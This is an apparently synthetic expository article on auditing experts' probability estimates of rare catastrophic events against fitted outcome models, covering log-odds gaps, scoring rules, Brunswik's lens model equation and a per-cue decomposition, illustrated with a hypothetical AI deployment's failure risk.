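# Auditing expert probability estimates of rare catastrophic events against fitted models

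## What an audit of an expert's probability compares

People who plan for rare disasters get their probabilities from expert judgment and from statistical models fitted to records of past events. The two often disagree. Auditing an expert's probability means trying to determine how much of the disagreement comes from weighing the same evidence differently, how much from things the expert knows that the model leaves out, and how much from inconsistency in the expert's own answers.

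Disagreements of this kind can be very large even inside one organisation. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it near 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

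In a hypothetical case, a company runs an AI system that acts on its customers' accounts. An expert who knows the system estimates a 4% chance of a severe failure in the coming year. A model fitted to the record of similar deployments gives 1%.

### Where the two numbers come from

The 4% comes from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for probabilities. Its best-known form is the Delphi method of the 1960s, in which experts answer in rounds and see each other's anonymized answers. Later protocols added performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces this history through nuclear safety and other high-stakes fields to recent work on AI risk, where some researchers now put the questions to panels of language models. Researchers usually turn to elicitation because data are scarce, which is the reason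 Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* for eliciting their parameters from experts.

A careful elicitation collects more than one number per question. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. The expert in the example might answer 4%, with bounds of 1% and 12% and a confidence of 80%. The model's figure would then be at the edge of the expert's range, a milder conflict than it would seem from the 4% alone.

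The 1% comes from an outcome model, a statistical model that turns past outcomes into a probability for a new case. Its raw material is cues, meaning recorded facts about a case that both the expert and the model can use: whether a human approves each action, say, or how many near misses the system had last year. The model multiplies each cue by a weight, which fixes how much the cue counts, and adds up the results:

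ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of failure, the x's are the cues, the w's are their weights and a is a starting level. The starting level depends largely on the base rate, which is how often the event happens across all cases. Twenty severe failures in 2,000 deployment-years would give a base rate of 1%.

### Measuring the gap in log-odds

The left side of that equation is the log-odds of p. A probability of 4% means odds of 4 to 96, and the natural logarithm of 4/96 is −3.18. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of −4.60. The expert's log-odds are therefore 1.42 higher than the model's, which means the expert's odds are about four times as high.

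The expert's and the model's percentages in the example differ by three points, but a three-point difference matters more at some probabilities than at others. Between 50% and 53%, the log-odds gap is only 0.12, which would change hardly any decision. The Shuttle estimates differ by just under one percentage point, yet their log-odds gap is 6.92, nearly five times the gap between the expert and the model. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, observes that intuition about small probabilities also seems to work in fractions or logarithms, and treats a forecast of zero as a different kind of statement from a forecast slightly above zero.

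The model's cue weights also add up in log-odds. A weight of 0.7 on a yes-or-no cue raises the log-odds by 0.7 when the answer is yes, which about doubles the odds whatever their starting value. An auditor can therefore divide a log-odds gap of 1.42 into parts that sum to 1.42. This doesn't work in percentage points, because the effect of one cue then depends on all the others.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, discussing forecasts of mass atrocities for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, said that forecasters gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities. He said the difference between 5% and 2% can matter a good deal for policy.

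### Four sources of a gap

The expert and the model may put different weights on the same cues. For example, the expert may find last year's near misses alarming, although near misses have predicted little in the past. An expert may also start every case from too high a base rate, which an auditor can treat as another difference in weights. Parole decisions in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s show how badly experts can weight cues. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe interviewers who rated prisoners' prospects with the prisoners' records in front of them. None of their ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any parole outcome. A formula using facts the interviewers also had (offence type, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is still weak.

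Private information is anything the expert knows that helps predict the outcome but is not among the cues. For example, the expert may have heard that the team responsible for the system's safeguards has just left. Doctors in hospital studies also have private information. In one study that Dawes and colleagues discuss, a critical care doctor predicted better than a scoring system, but the doctor had examined the patient. The doctor may have had better judgment or only better data, since a model that included the examination findings might have predicted better than the doctor. When the expert has more information, the result is unambiguous only if the model predicts better.

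An auditor usually cannot see the evidence the expert saw. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes two ways to handle this. Game theorists treat the expert as someone with private knowledge, and possibly a stake in the decision, who may slant the answer. Bayesian decision theorists assume the expert reports honestly and ask how much a listener should revise their own estimate after hearing the report. The example takes the Bayesian approach, but in a real audit the auditor should check that the honesty assumption is reasonable, because an expert whose budget grows with the perceived risk has an incentive to overstate it.

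Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. The same expert, asked about the same deployment next month, might say 2%. When the true chance is near zero, noise tends to raise the average estimate, because estimates cannot fall below zero and so have more room to err on the high side. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* attributes part of the well-known overestimation of rare events to this effect. If the true chance in the example is 1% and noise moves the log-odds up or down by 1.42 with equal likelihood, the expert says 4% half the time and 0.24% the other half. The average answer is 2.1%, about twice the true chance, even though the expert has no tilt on the log-odds scale.

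The model itself may be in error. Its weights may rest on very few failures, its cues may omit something important, or the systems now in use may differ from those in the record. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the general point in one line of algebra. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

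A model supplies only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe X if the argument A is sound. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They allow a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. In the example, a 10% chance that the model is unsound, with a 10% yearly chance of failure if it is, would raise the yearly probability from 1% to 1.9%. Those inputs are guesses, but when the stated probability is tiny, almost any allowance for error raises it.

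### Why the gap does not show who is wrong

An expert and a model can disagree about every case and both be calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 4% of the cases given a 4% chance of failure end in failure. Suppose a model gives each of 100 deployments a 1% chance of failure, but 20 of them really carry a 4% chance and the other 80 a 0.25% chance. The average is exactly 1%, so the model is calibrated. An expert who can tell the two groups apart and gives each its true probability is also calibrated, but disagrees with the model about every deployment. Calibration on average therefore does not make individual predictions reliable, as Allen (2026) notes in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*.

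A forecaster who responds to irrelevant information can produce the same spread of probabilities as one who responds to relevant information. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin, where the forecaster must give the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses says 0.25. Someone who has seen the first toss says 0.5 after a head and 0 after a tail. A third forecaster sees an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first of the pair, and also says 0.5 or 0 equally often. Over many rounds, the informed and misinformed forecasters' answers have the same variance, 0.0625, but the covariance with the outcome is 0.0625 for the informed forecaster and zero for the misinformed one. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, and arguably impossible, to separate noise from bias in forecasts of a single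 event.

General arguments about which way to lean conflict. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests giving extra weight to very low probabilities, because a calibrated forecaster needs good evidence to go so low, whereas an ill-informed one may give a high number for lack of evidence. That supports the model's 1%, while the argument from Ord and colleagues supports a higher figure. The first argument assumes that the model is calibrated, which is one of the things the audit has to check.

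### Why rare events resist the usual check

The usual way to check forecasts is to wait and count how often the predicted events happen. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, explains that this takes many cases because any forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is compatible with either outcome. It adds that for rare events, even a full year of weather provides limited statistics.

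If the deployment runs for ten years without a severe failure and the yearly chance stays constant, the probability of that record is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, under the model's 1% estimate and 0.96¹⁰, or 0.665, under the expert's 4%. The ratio is 1.36, so someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely would now give the model's a 58% chance of being right. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in the model's favour would take almost a century without a failure. One failure in the ten years would favour the expert's estimate, but only by about three to one.

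Scoring rules have the same problem. A scoring rule grades a forecast against the outcome, and a proper one gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and lower scores are better. In a year without a failure, the expert's estimate of 4% scores 0.0016 and the model's estimate of 1% scores 0.0001. In a year with a failure, they score 0.9216 and 0.9801. If one of the estimates is exactly right, its expected lead is 0.0009 a year, but the yearly difference in scores has a standard deviation of about 0.012 if the true probability is 4%, or 0.006 if it is 1%. The expected lead therefore reaches two standard errors only after about 680 deployment-years in the first case and 180 in the second.

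Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, made a similar comparison for earthquakes. They tested a forecast probability of 0.001 against one a third as large, over 10,000 places, and declared a winner only when a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. With the Brier score, they found no winner 79% of the time when the higher forecast was true and 85% of the time when the lower one was. The test was so often inconclusive because 10,000 places contain only about ten earthquakes under the higher forecast and about three under the lower.

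The Brier score is also weak for small probabilities because it uses absolute differences. In Jewson's example, the true chance is 1 in 1,000, and a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 400, even though zero means the event is impossible and it does happen. Similarly, if the true chance at the deployment were 1.9%, a forecast of zero would get a better expected score than the expert's 4%.

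Jewson would replace the Brier score with a score based on likelihood, which amounts to the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the logarithmic score as more sensitive to low-probability forecasts. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero for an event that then happens, but it cannot make up for a lack of events. In the earthquake comparison, using it cut the share of undecided results from 79% to 70% when the higher forecast was true, but left the share at 85% when the lower forecast was true.

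### What data an audit needs

An audit needs a set of cases because one forecast and one outcome cannot separate the four sources. It needs many judgments by the same expert, because only a series shows how that expert weighs the cues and how inconsistent the judgments are. It also needs the cues for each case, recorded as they stood when the expert judged it, and some outcomes, because without them private information cannot be distinguished from noise.

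Turtel and colleagues used 965 resolved questions to split the errors of language-model forecasters into bias, information and noise. About 275 of the questions (28.5%) had resolved "yes". At a base rate of 1% per deployment-year, collecting that many events would take about 27,500 deployment-years.

Organisations can also fail to collect data that was available to them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA officially preferred engineering judgment to probabilities, so it did not gather the test and flight data that a quantitative risk assessment required. The agency then lacked the statistics that might have shown whether its judgment was sound.

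Expert judgments about AI catastrophes are plentiful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts and experienced forecasters for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. An auditor could also ask the same people about dozens of invented scenarios with the cues written out; in the cybersecurity study, a single risk model required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. But auditors lack a body of real cases with recorded cues, some of which ended in catastrophe. Forecasts that run to 2100 cannot be scored for decades, so one tournament on existential risk had forecasters predict each other's forecasts instead,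 as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes.

The absence of catastrophes is still weak evidence. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. If the yearly chance of an attack were 30%, the probability of ten years without one would be under 3%. But ten years without an attack would do little to distinguish a yearly chance of 4% from one of 1%.

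## The lens model equation: why judgments and outcomes agree

The lens model equation is the usual tool for finding out why an expert's judgments agree with outcomes. Psychologists developed it in 1964 to study clinicians. An auditor needs a set of cases, each with its cues, the expert's judgment and the outcome. The equation divides the correlation between judgments and outcomes into a part that comes from the recorded cues and a part that comes from anything else.

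### Brunswik's lens

The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how people judge things they cannot observe directly. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist guessing the height of a skyscraper. The tourist can count the floors or look at nearby buildings, but neither cue determines the exact height. Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens between the person and the object. The cues are linked to the object on one side and to the person's judgment on the other, so a researcher can study both sides in the same way. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, note that the idea came from Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, who did not try to quantify it.

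Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, brought the lens model into the study of clinical judgment, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. In Hammond's 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots. The median correlation between each psychologist's estimates and the patients' tested IQs was 0.47.

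Such a correlation could be low because inkblot responses carry little information about IQ, because the psychologists relied on the wrong features, or because they used the right ones inconsistently. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch showed how to separate these causes in 1964, and Tucker proposed an alternative formulation the same year.

### Deriving the equation

The auditor fits two regressions to the same cases. A regression finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to a target, in the sense of least squared error. With the outcomes as the target, this produces an outcome model. With the expert's judgments as the target, it produces a policy model, which describes how that expert weighs the cues:

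Ye = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + Ze

Ys = v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ + … + Zs

Ye is the outcome and Ys is the judgment (e stands for "environment" and s for "subject"). The X's are the cues, the w's are the outcome model's weights, and the v's are the expert's weights. Ze and Zs are the residuals, the parts of Ye and Ys that the weighted sums leave unexplained.

Let Pe and Ps be the two weighted sums, so that Ye = Pe + Ze and Ys = Ps + Zs. If the auditor rescales outcomes and judgments to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the correlation between them equals their covariance, which has four parts:

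ra = cov(Pe, Ps) + cov(Pe, Zs) + cov(Ze, Ps) + cov(Ze, Zs)

The two middle parts are zero. Least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue, since otherwise different weights would have fitted better. Pe and Ps are weighted sums of those cues, so they are uncorrelated with the residuals too. This requires both regressions to use the same cues.

Each remaining covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. On the rescaled data, the standard deviation of Pe equals the correlation between the outcomes and the outcome model's predictions, written Re. The standard deviation of Ze is then √(1 − Re²), because the variances of Pe and Ze add up to one. The same reasoning applies to the expert's side, with Rs in place of Re. The result is the lens model equation:

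ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- ra, the achievement, is the correlation between judgments and outcomes.
- Re, the predictability of the outcomes, is the correlation between the outcomes and the outcome model's predictions.
- Rs, the consistency of the expert, is the correlation between the judgments and the policy model's predictions.
- G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two models' predictions.
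- C, the residual correlation, is the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

Suppose an auditor compares an expert's risk ratings with the losses that followed across several hundred deployments, and finds that Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.8, G is 0.7 and C is 0.3. The cues contribute 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336 and the residuals contribute 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144, so the achievement is 0.48. If the expert used the outcome model's weights and nothing else changed, achievement would rise to 0.624, slightly better than the 0.6 of the outcome model alone. Misweighting the cues therefore lowers the expert's achievement by 0.144, which is more than the 0.024 advantage the expert would otherwise have over the model.

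The equation holds for any data, whether or not the expert adds up weighted cues. The names of its terms can still mislead, because G measures agreement between predictions, which can be high even when the two sets of weights are completely different. For example, if two cues have a correlation of 0.9, and the outcomes depend only on one while the expert uses only the other, G is 0.9.

Rs falls below 1 whenever the judgments depart from a fixed weighted sum, whether through inconsistency, private information, a rule with exceptions or a change in the expert's weights. Scholten and colleagues object to the method because people who are still learning a task change their weights as they go. Measuring inconsistency directly requires showing the expert some cases twice. Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013) did so in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment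 judgements*, where five of the 25 patients that each nurse assessed were repeats.

### What five decades of studies found

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collects lens model results for 259 task environments from 78 papers. An environment is one judgment task in one setting, with 19 judges on average, each making 88 judgments. The journal version, published in 2008 under the same title, covers 249 environments from 86 papers. The figures below are means from the 2007 working paper. The last column is the policy model's correlation with the outcomes minus the judges' correlation with them.

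| Environments | Number | ra | G | Re | Rs | C | Policy model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Cues given to the judges | 211 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Cues found by the judges | 40 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

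Putting the overall means into the equation gives 0.51 for the cues and 0.02 for the residuals. (The sum is 0.53 rather than 0.55 because multiplying means does not generally give the mean of the products.) On these figures, almost all the agreement between judgments and outcomes came from the cues.

The value of 0.02 for C is probably too low for experts at work. Many experimental papers reported no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for them. That is reasonable for a laboratory task in which the researcher generates the outcomes from the displayed cues plus random error, because no other information could help the judge. But 208 of the environments were laboratory studies, so the 0.02 largely reflects such tasks. Where the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, C averaged 0.13, and Karelaia and Hogarth infer that these judges used information the researchers had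 left out of their models.

C was highest for experts, at 0.17. Using the experts' mean values, the residuals contribute about 0.06 of an achievement of 0.48, or 13%, compared with 2% for novices. The experts also matched the outcome weights less well, but their tasks were less predictable. After adjusting for predictability and C, Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant effect of expertise on matching or achievement, although experts applied their weights more consistently.

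Experts on rare catastrophes seldom learn how their cases turned out. This may handicap them less than expected, because Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback improved performance in learning experiments. Judges learned more when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcomes. An auditor could do the same by showing the expert the outcome model's weights, but the expert's later judgments would no longer be independent of the model.

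### What the residual correlation can mean

A positive C can reflect private information, but it is not necessarily a measure of it. A cue missing from the regressions makes C positive if the expert knows about it and it helps predict the outcome. In the running example, an expert who has heard that the safeguards team has left will rate the deployment as riskier than the policy model predicts. If such departures do precede failures, the outcomes will also be worse than the outcome model predicts.

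But C can be large even when the expert knows nothing beyond the recorded cues. Suppose losses are high only when a system can move money and acts without human approval. Each feature is independently present in half the deployments, and chance accounts for half the variance in losses. The expert knows the rule and gives a high rating only when both features are present. A weighted sum of the two cues cannot reproduce that pattern, so both regressions leave part of it in their residuals. G is then 1, Re is 0.58, Rs is 0.82 and C is 0.5. Adding a third cue for "both present" would leave no residual in the expert's judgments. Scholten and colleagues likewise name configural judgment, in which the meaning of one cue depends on another, as a reason for C to differ from zero.

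The missing cue may also be public. If the expert considers a system's age and the auditor forgot to include it, C will be positive even though anyone could have looked the age up. A judgment recorded after news of the outcome has leaked will also raise C. If the operator acts on the expert's warnings and prevents the failures, C can be negative even for an expert with excellent information.

A C of zero also doesn't prove that the expert has no private information. If safeguards teams tend to leave systems that already have many near misses, the regressions will attribute part of the expert's knowledge to the near misses. Noise in the judgments also pulls C toward zero. With 88 judgments, the average in the meta-analysis, C has a standard error of about 0.11, so a value of 0.13 for one expert means little without a formal test.

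Karelaia and Hogarth report a correlation of 0.28 between C and achievement across environments, and take it as a sign of omitted variables or non-linear use of cues. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because C is itself a component of achievement.

### Replacing experts with their policy models

If inconsistency costs experts accuracy, their policy models might predict better than they do. A policy model applies the expert's own weights to every case in exactly the same way. Psychologists call this replacement "bootstrapping", which has nothing to do with the statistical resampling method of that name. The policy model's correlation with the outcomes is G·Re. It therefore predicts better than the expert when

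G·Re·(1 − Rs) > C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

The left side is how much the expert loses by having a consistency below 1, and the right side is how much the expert gains from everything outside the weighted sum. In the worked case the policy model reaches 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, below the expert's 0.48, so replacing the expert with the model would make predictions worse. If C were below 0.175 instead of 0.3, the model would predict better than the expert.

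In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the policy models averaged 0.64 and the judges 0.55. The models did better in every category of task, but by only 0.01 when the judges were experts. These comparisons also used the same cases to fit and assess the models, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that a proper test needs new cases.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, repeated the comparison on 52 tasks from 35 studies, excluding studies in which judges received feedback or could learn. The average gain was 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices, and 0.03 for experts (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). On a subset of the studies, correcting for measurement error and similar artifacts raised the estimated gain from 0.07 to 0.23.

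Results varied widely between tasks around this average. Policy models of students who estimated marathon times did better than the students by 0.16 to 0.24. The difference was zero in all four tasks that involved forecasting temperature or rain. Policy models of clinicians who judged IQ from inkblots did worse than the clinicians by 0.14 and 0.17 in one study, but better by 0.05 in another. Kaufmann and Wittmann's task-by-task figures, rounded to two decimals, show the model ahead in 35 tasks, level in six and behind in 11. In their text they report 42 tasks in the model's favour, which is close to the 41 wins and ties combined.

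Policy models are attractive for rare events because fitting one requires no outcomes. An auditor can ask an expert about 100 invented scenarios and fit a model to the answers, which removes much of the noise. But the model also removes any private information, and the auditor can't compare the two effects without outcomes, because G, Re and C all depend on them.

### When the outcome is a rare yes or no

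The correlations in these studies are far higher than anyone could achieve for a rare event. Suppose that 1% of deployments fail each year, and that half of them carry a true risk of 0.5% and the other half 1.5%. A perfect forecaster states the true risk every time. The covariance between those forecasts and the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts, so the correlation is the ratio of the standard deviations:

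0.005 / √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.005 / 0.0995 ≈ 0.05

Achievement cannot exceed 0.05 here, and neither can the true value of Re. The forecasts are still useful because they identify the half of the deployments in which three quarters of the failures will happen. The correlation is low because even a high-risk deployment almost always goes a year without failing. Its size depends on both the base rate and the spread of the true risks. If a tenth of the deployments carried a 10% risk and the rest none, the base rate would still be 1%, but a perfect forecast would have a correlation of 0.30 with the outcomes.

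The same ceiling limits C. If the model's cues are useless and the expert can tell the two groups apart perfectly, C is 0.05. The average C in the meta-analysis was also 0.05, but there it reflected almost no knowledge beyond the cues, while here it reflects the most that anyone could know. An auditor would need about 1,600 deployment-years, including about 16 failures, for a correlation of 0.05 to reach two standard errors.

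Researchers often avoid the problem by selecting cases. From the records of 673 emergency admissions, Yang and colleagues chose ten patients who later deteriorated and ten who did not. If an auditor selected equal numbers of failed and successful deployments, the perfect forecast's correlation would rise from 0.05 to 0.26 with no change in the forecaster's skill. An achievement figure from a balanced sample therefore doesn't estimate achievement in ordinary use.

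A yes-or-no outcome also causes trouble for the regressions. The lens model equation remains valid if the auditor codes failure as 1 and success as 0, but a straight-line model of a 1% risk can easily predict negative probabilities. Logistic regression, which adds up the cue weights in log-odds, avoids this. Yang and colleagues used it for both the outcomes and the nurses' yes-or-no judgments, and their version of the equation has four terms. If Pe and Ps are now predicted probabilities, and each p or z is the standard deviation of the matching P or Z divided by that of the actual outcomes or judgments, then

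ra = G·pe·ps + C₁·ze·zs + C₂·pe·zs + C₃·ze·ps.

C₁ corresponds to C in the linear equation. C₂ is the correlation between the outcome model's predictions and the expert's residuals, and C₃ is the correlation between the policy model's predictions and the outcome residuals. C₂ and C₃ are zero in the linear equation because its predictions are weighted sums of the cues. Predicted probabilities are nonlinear functions of such sums, so they can be correlated with the residuals.

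The logistic version is unreliable with data like the nurses', which covered only 20 distinct patients and had strongly correlated cues. Many of the regressions had large standard errors, and Yang and colleagues dropped one of the five cues, the patient's level of consciousness, to get usable results. Achievement and G were both lower when the nurses assessed a computerised mannequin than when they read the same cases on paper. An audit based on written scenarios may therefore overstate how well experts perform at work.

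*Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria* (Hamm and Yang, 2016) compares four versions of the lens model equation on the same data. One is a hybrid that uses a logistic model for the outcomes and a linear model for judgments that participants had qualified with confidence ratings. The logistic version accounted for the largest share of achievement but was the most vulnerable to correlated cues in a small set of cases. For up to a quarter of participants, the choice of version changed which cue appeared most important.

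The hybrid is the closest match to an audit of stated probabilities. The auditor can regress the log-odds of the expert's answers on the cues with an ordinary linear model and use logistic regression only for the outcomes. C₃ then drops out, because the expert's predictions are again weighted sums of the cues and logistic residuals are uncorrelated with every cue in the model. C₂ remains, and an auditor should report it separately from C₁ because it reflects the curve of the outcome model, not private information.

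### Errors that a correlation misses

All these versions describe how judgments and outcomes vary together, using correlations, which don't measure whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. Suppose the expert states 2% for deployments with a true risk of 0.5%, and 6% for those with a true risk of 1.5%. The correlation between the estimates and the outcomes is still 0.05, the highest possible, although each estimate is four times the true risk.

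In 1988 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to account for such errors by splitting up a skill score, which measures the improvement of a forecast over a simple reference. With the base rate as the reference and the Brier score as the measure of error, the split is

skill = r² − (r − sf/so)² − ((f̄ − ō)/so)²

where r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, sf and so are their standard deviations, and f̄ and ō are their means. The second term is conditional bias, which penalises forecasts that vary too much or too little for the information they contain. The last is unconditional bias, the penalty for being too high or too low on average. The perfect forecaster in the example has no bias and a skill of 0.0025. For the expert who states 2% and 6%, the terms are 0.0025 − 0.0227 − 0.0909, a skill of −0.11. Someone who knew only the base rate and said 1% every time would get a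 better Brier score, despite being unable to tell one deployment from another.

This split has the same weakness as the Brier score when probabilities are small. Squared error also penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, which Karelaia and Hogarth list as a limitation of the lens model itself. A safety regulator who would rather act on ten false alarms than miss one disaster needs a different measure.

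Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*, combined Murphy's two biases with an expanded lens model. Their other five components are the predictability of the environment, the fidelity of the information system, the match between environment and forecaster, how reliably the forecaster acquires information, and how reliably the forecaster processes it. In the running example, fidelity would be poor if the logs omitted near misses, and acquisition would be unreliable if the expert misread complete logs. Either problem could lower the expert's achievement by the same amount, but better logging would help only with the omissions.

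## Splitting the gap in a single case

The lens model equation describes how an expert's judgments relate to outcomes across many cases. A regulator deciding about one deployment needs to know why, for example, the expert puts its chance of failure at 4% when the outcome model's estimate is 1%. The policy model provides a third estimate for the same deployment, which lets the auditor split the gap into two parts.

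### The identity

The auditor enters the deployment's cues into the policy model and gets the probability that this expert would usually give to a case with those cues. Writing L for log-odds,

L(expert) − L(outcome model) = [L(policy model) − L(outcome model)] + [L(expert) − L(policy model)]

The policy model's term cancels, so the equation holds for any values. The first bracket is the shared-information part. Its two models use the same cues for the same case, so they can differ only in their weights and starting levels. The second bracket is the remainder, which may reflect private information, a reaction to an unusual combination of cues, or noise.

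Suppose the policy model gives 2.5%. The log-odds are then −3.178 for the expert, −3.664 for the policy model and −4.595 for the outcome model. Of the 1.42 gap between the expert and the outcome model, 0.93 is the shared-information part and 0.49 is the remainder. In terms of odds, the expert's usual weights multiply the outcome model's odds by 2.5, and something else about this case multiplies them by another 1.6.

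The auditor should fit the policy model without the case under audit, because including the case pulls the fit towards it and makes the remainder look too small. In a least-squares fit, the remainder shrinks by a fraction called the leverage of the case. The average leverage is the number of fitted coefficients divided by the number of cases. With four coefficients and 20 cases, the average leverage is 0.2, so a remainder of 0.49 would typically come out as 0.39.

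### What each cue contributes

The shared-information part breaks down further. If a and b are the starting levels of the outcome model and the policy model, and w and v are their weights, then

L(policy model) − L(outcome model) = (b − a) + (v₁ − w₁)x₁ + (v₂ − w₂)x₂ + …

Each cue contributes the difference between its two weights, multiplied by its value in this case. Three invented cues produce the figures in the example:

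| Cue | Value | Outcome model's weight | Expert's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses last year | 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.80 |
| No human approval of actions | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Can move money | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Starting level | | −6.10 | −5.87 | +0.23 |
| Total | | | | +0.93 |

Near misses account for most of the disagreement. If the expert adopted the outcome model's weight on them and changed nothing else, the expert's estimate would fall from 4% to 1.8%. The expert also gives less weight to missing human approval than past failures would justify, which partly offsets the disagreement about near misses.

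The table doesn't show that the expert's weights are wrong, since the outcome model's weights may be wrong instead. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, argue that stable differences in weights often reflect honest differences of opinion and deserve discussion. They describe how investigators at a US agency that regulates trucking companies were setting different fines for identical violations. In 2005 a team that included one of the three asked the investigators to set fines for the same cases and worked out each investigator's weights. The investigators had not known that they weighted the legal criteria differently, and the size of the disagreement surprised them. Over several rounds they agreed on a common formula, which the agency then gave to all its investigators.

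Economists use the same algebra to study pay gaps. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) sets out how they divide a difference in average log wages between two groups into two parts. The first comes from differences in characteristics, such as education, and the second from differences in how much each characteristic affects wages. In an audit, both models are applied to the same deployment, so the characteristics don't differ and the whole shared-information part is of the second kind. Its breakdown by characteristic can therefore depend on arbitrary coding choices.

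Suppose the auditor records near misses as the number above an average of three. This deployment's value is then 1 instead of 4, and the contribution of near misses falls from 0.80 to 0.20. The other 0.60 moves to the starting level, which now contributes 0.83, and the total is still 0.93. Jann concludes that the breakdown is meaningful only for variables with a natural zero. A score on a 1-to-7 safety scale has no natural zero, unlike a count of near misses.

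Yes-or-no cues have no natural zero either, because someone must choose which answer counts as 1. *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca and Ransom, 1999) showed that this choice makes the separate contributions arbitrary. If the auditor codes the presence of human approval as 1, instead of its absence, the cue's value here is 0 and it contributes nothing. The −0.30 becomes part of the starting level, which changes from +0.23 to −0.07. The expert then seems to start slightly too low instead of too high, although no estimate has changed.

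A contribution is therefore relative to a reference case, which the auditor should name. Measuring every cue from its average is a sensible default, because the starting-level line then shows the gap between the expert and the model on a typical deployment, and the other lines show what is special about this one.

### Choices that change the split

Recoding leaves the total of 0.93 alone, but changing the list of cues does not. Suppose the expert has heard that the safeguards team has left, which usually raises this expert's log-odds by 0.40. The auditor adds the departure to the cues and refits both models. If departures are rare and unrelated to the other cues, the old weights hardly move, and the result depends on how well departures have predicted failures:

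| Outcome model's weight on a departure | Outcome model's estimate | Gap | Shared | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 1.0% | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.42 | 1.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 | 1.2% | 1.27 | 1.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 1.5% | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

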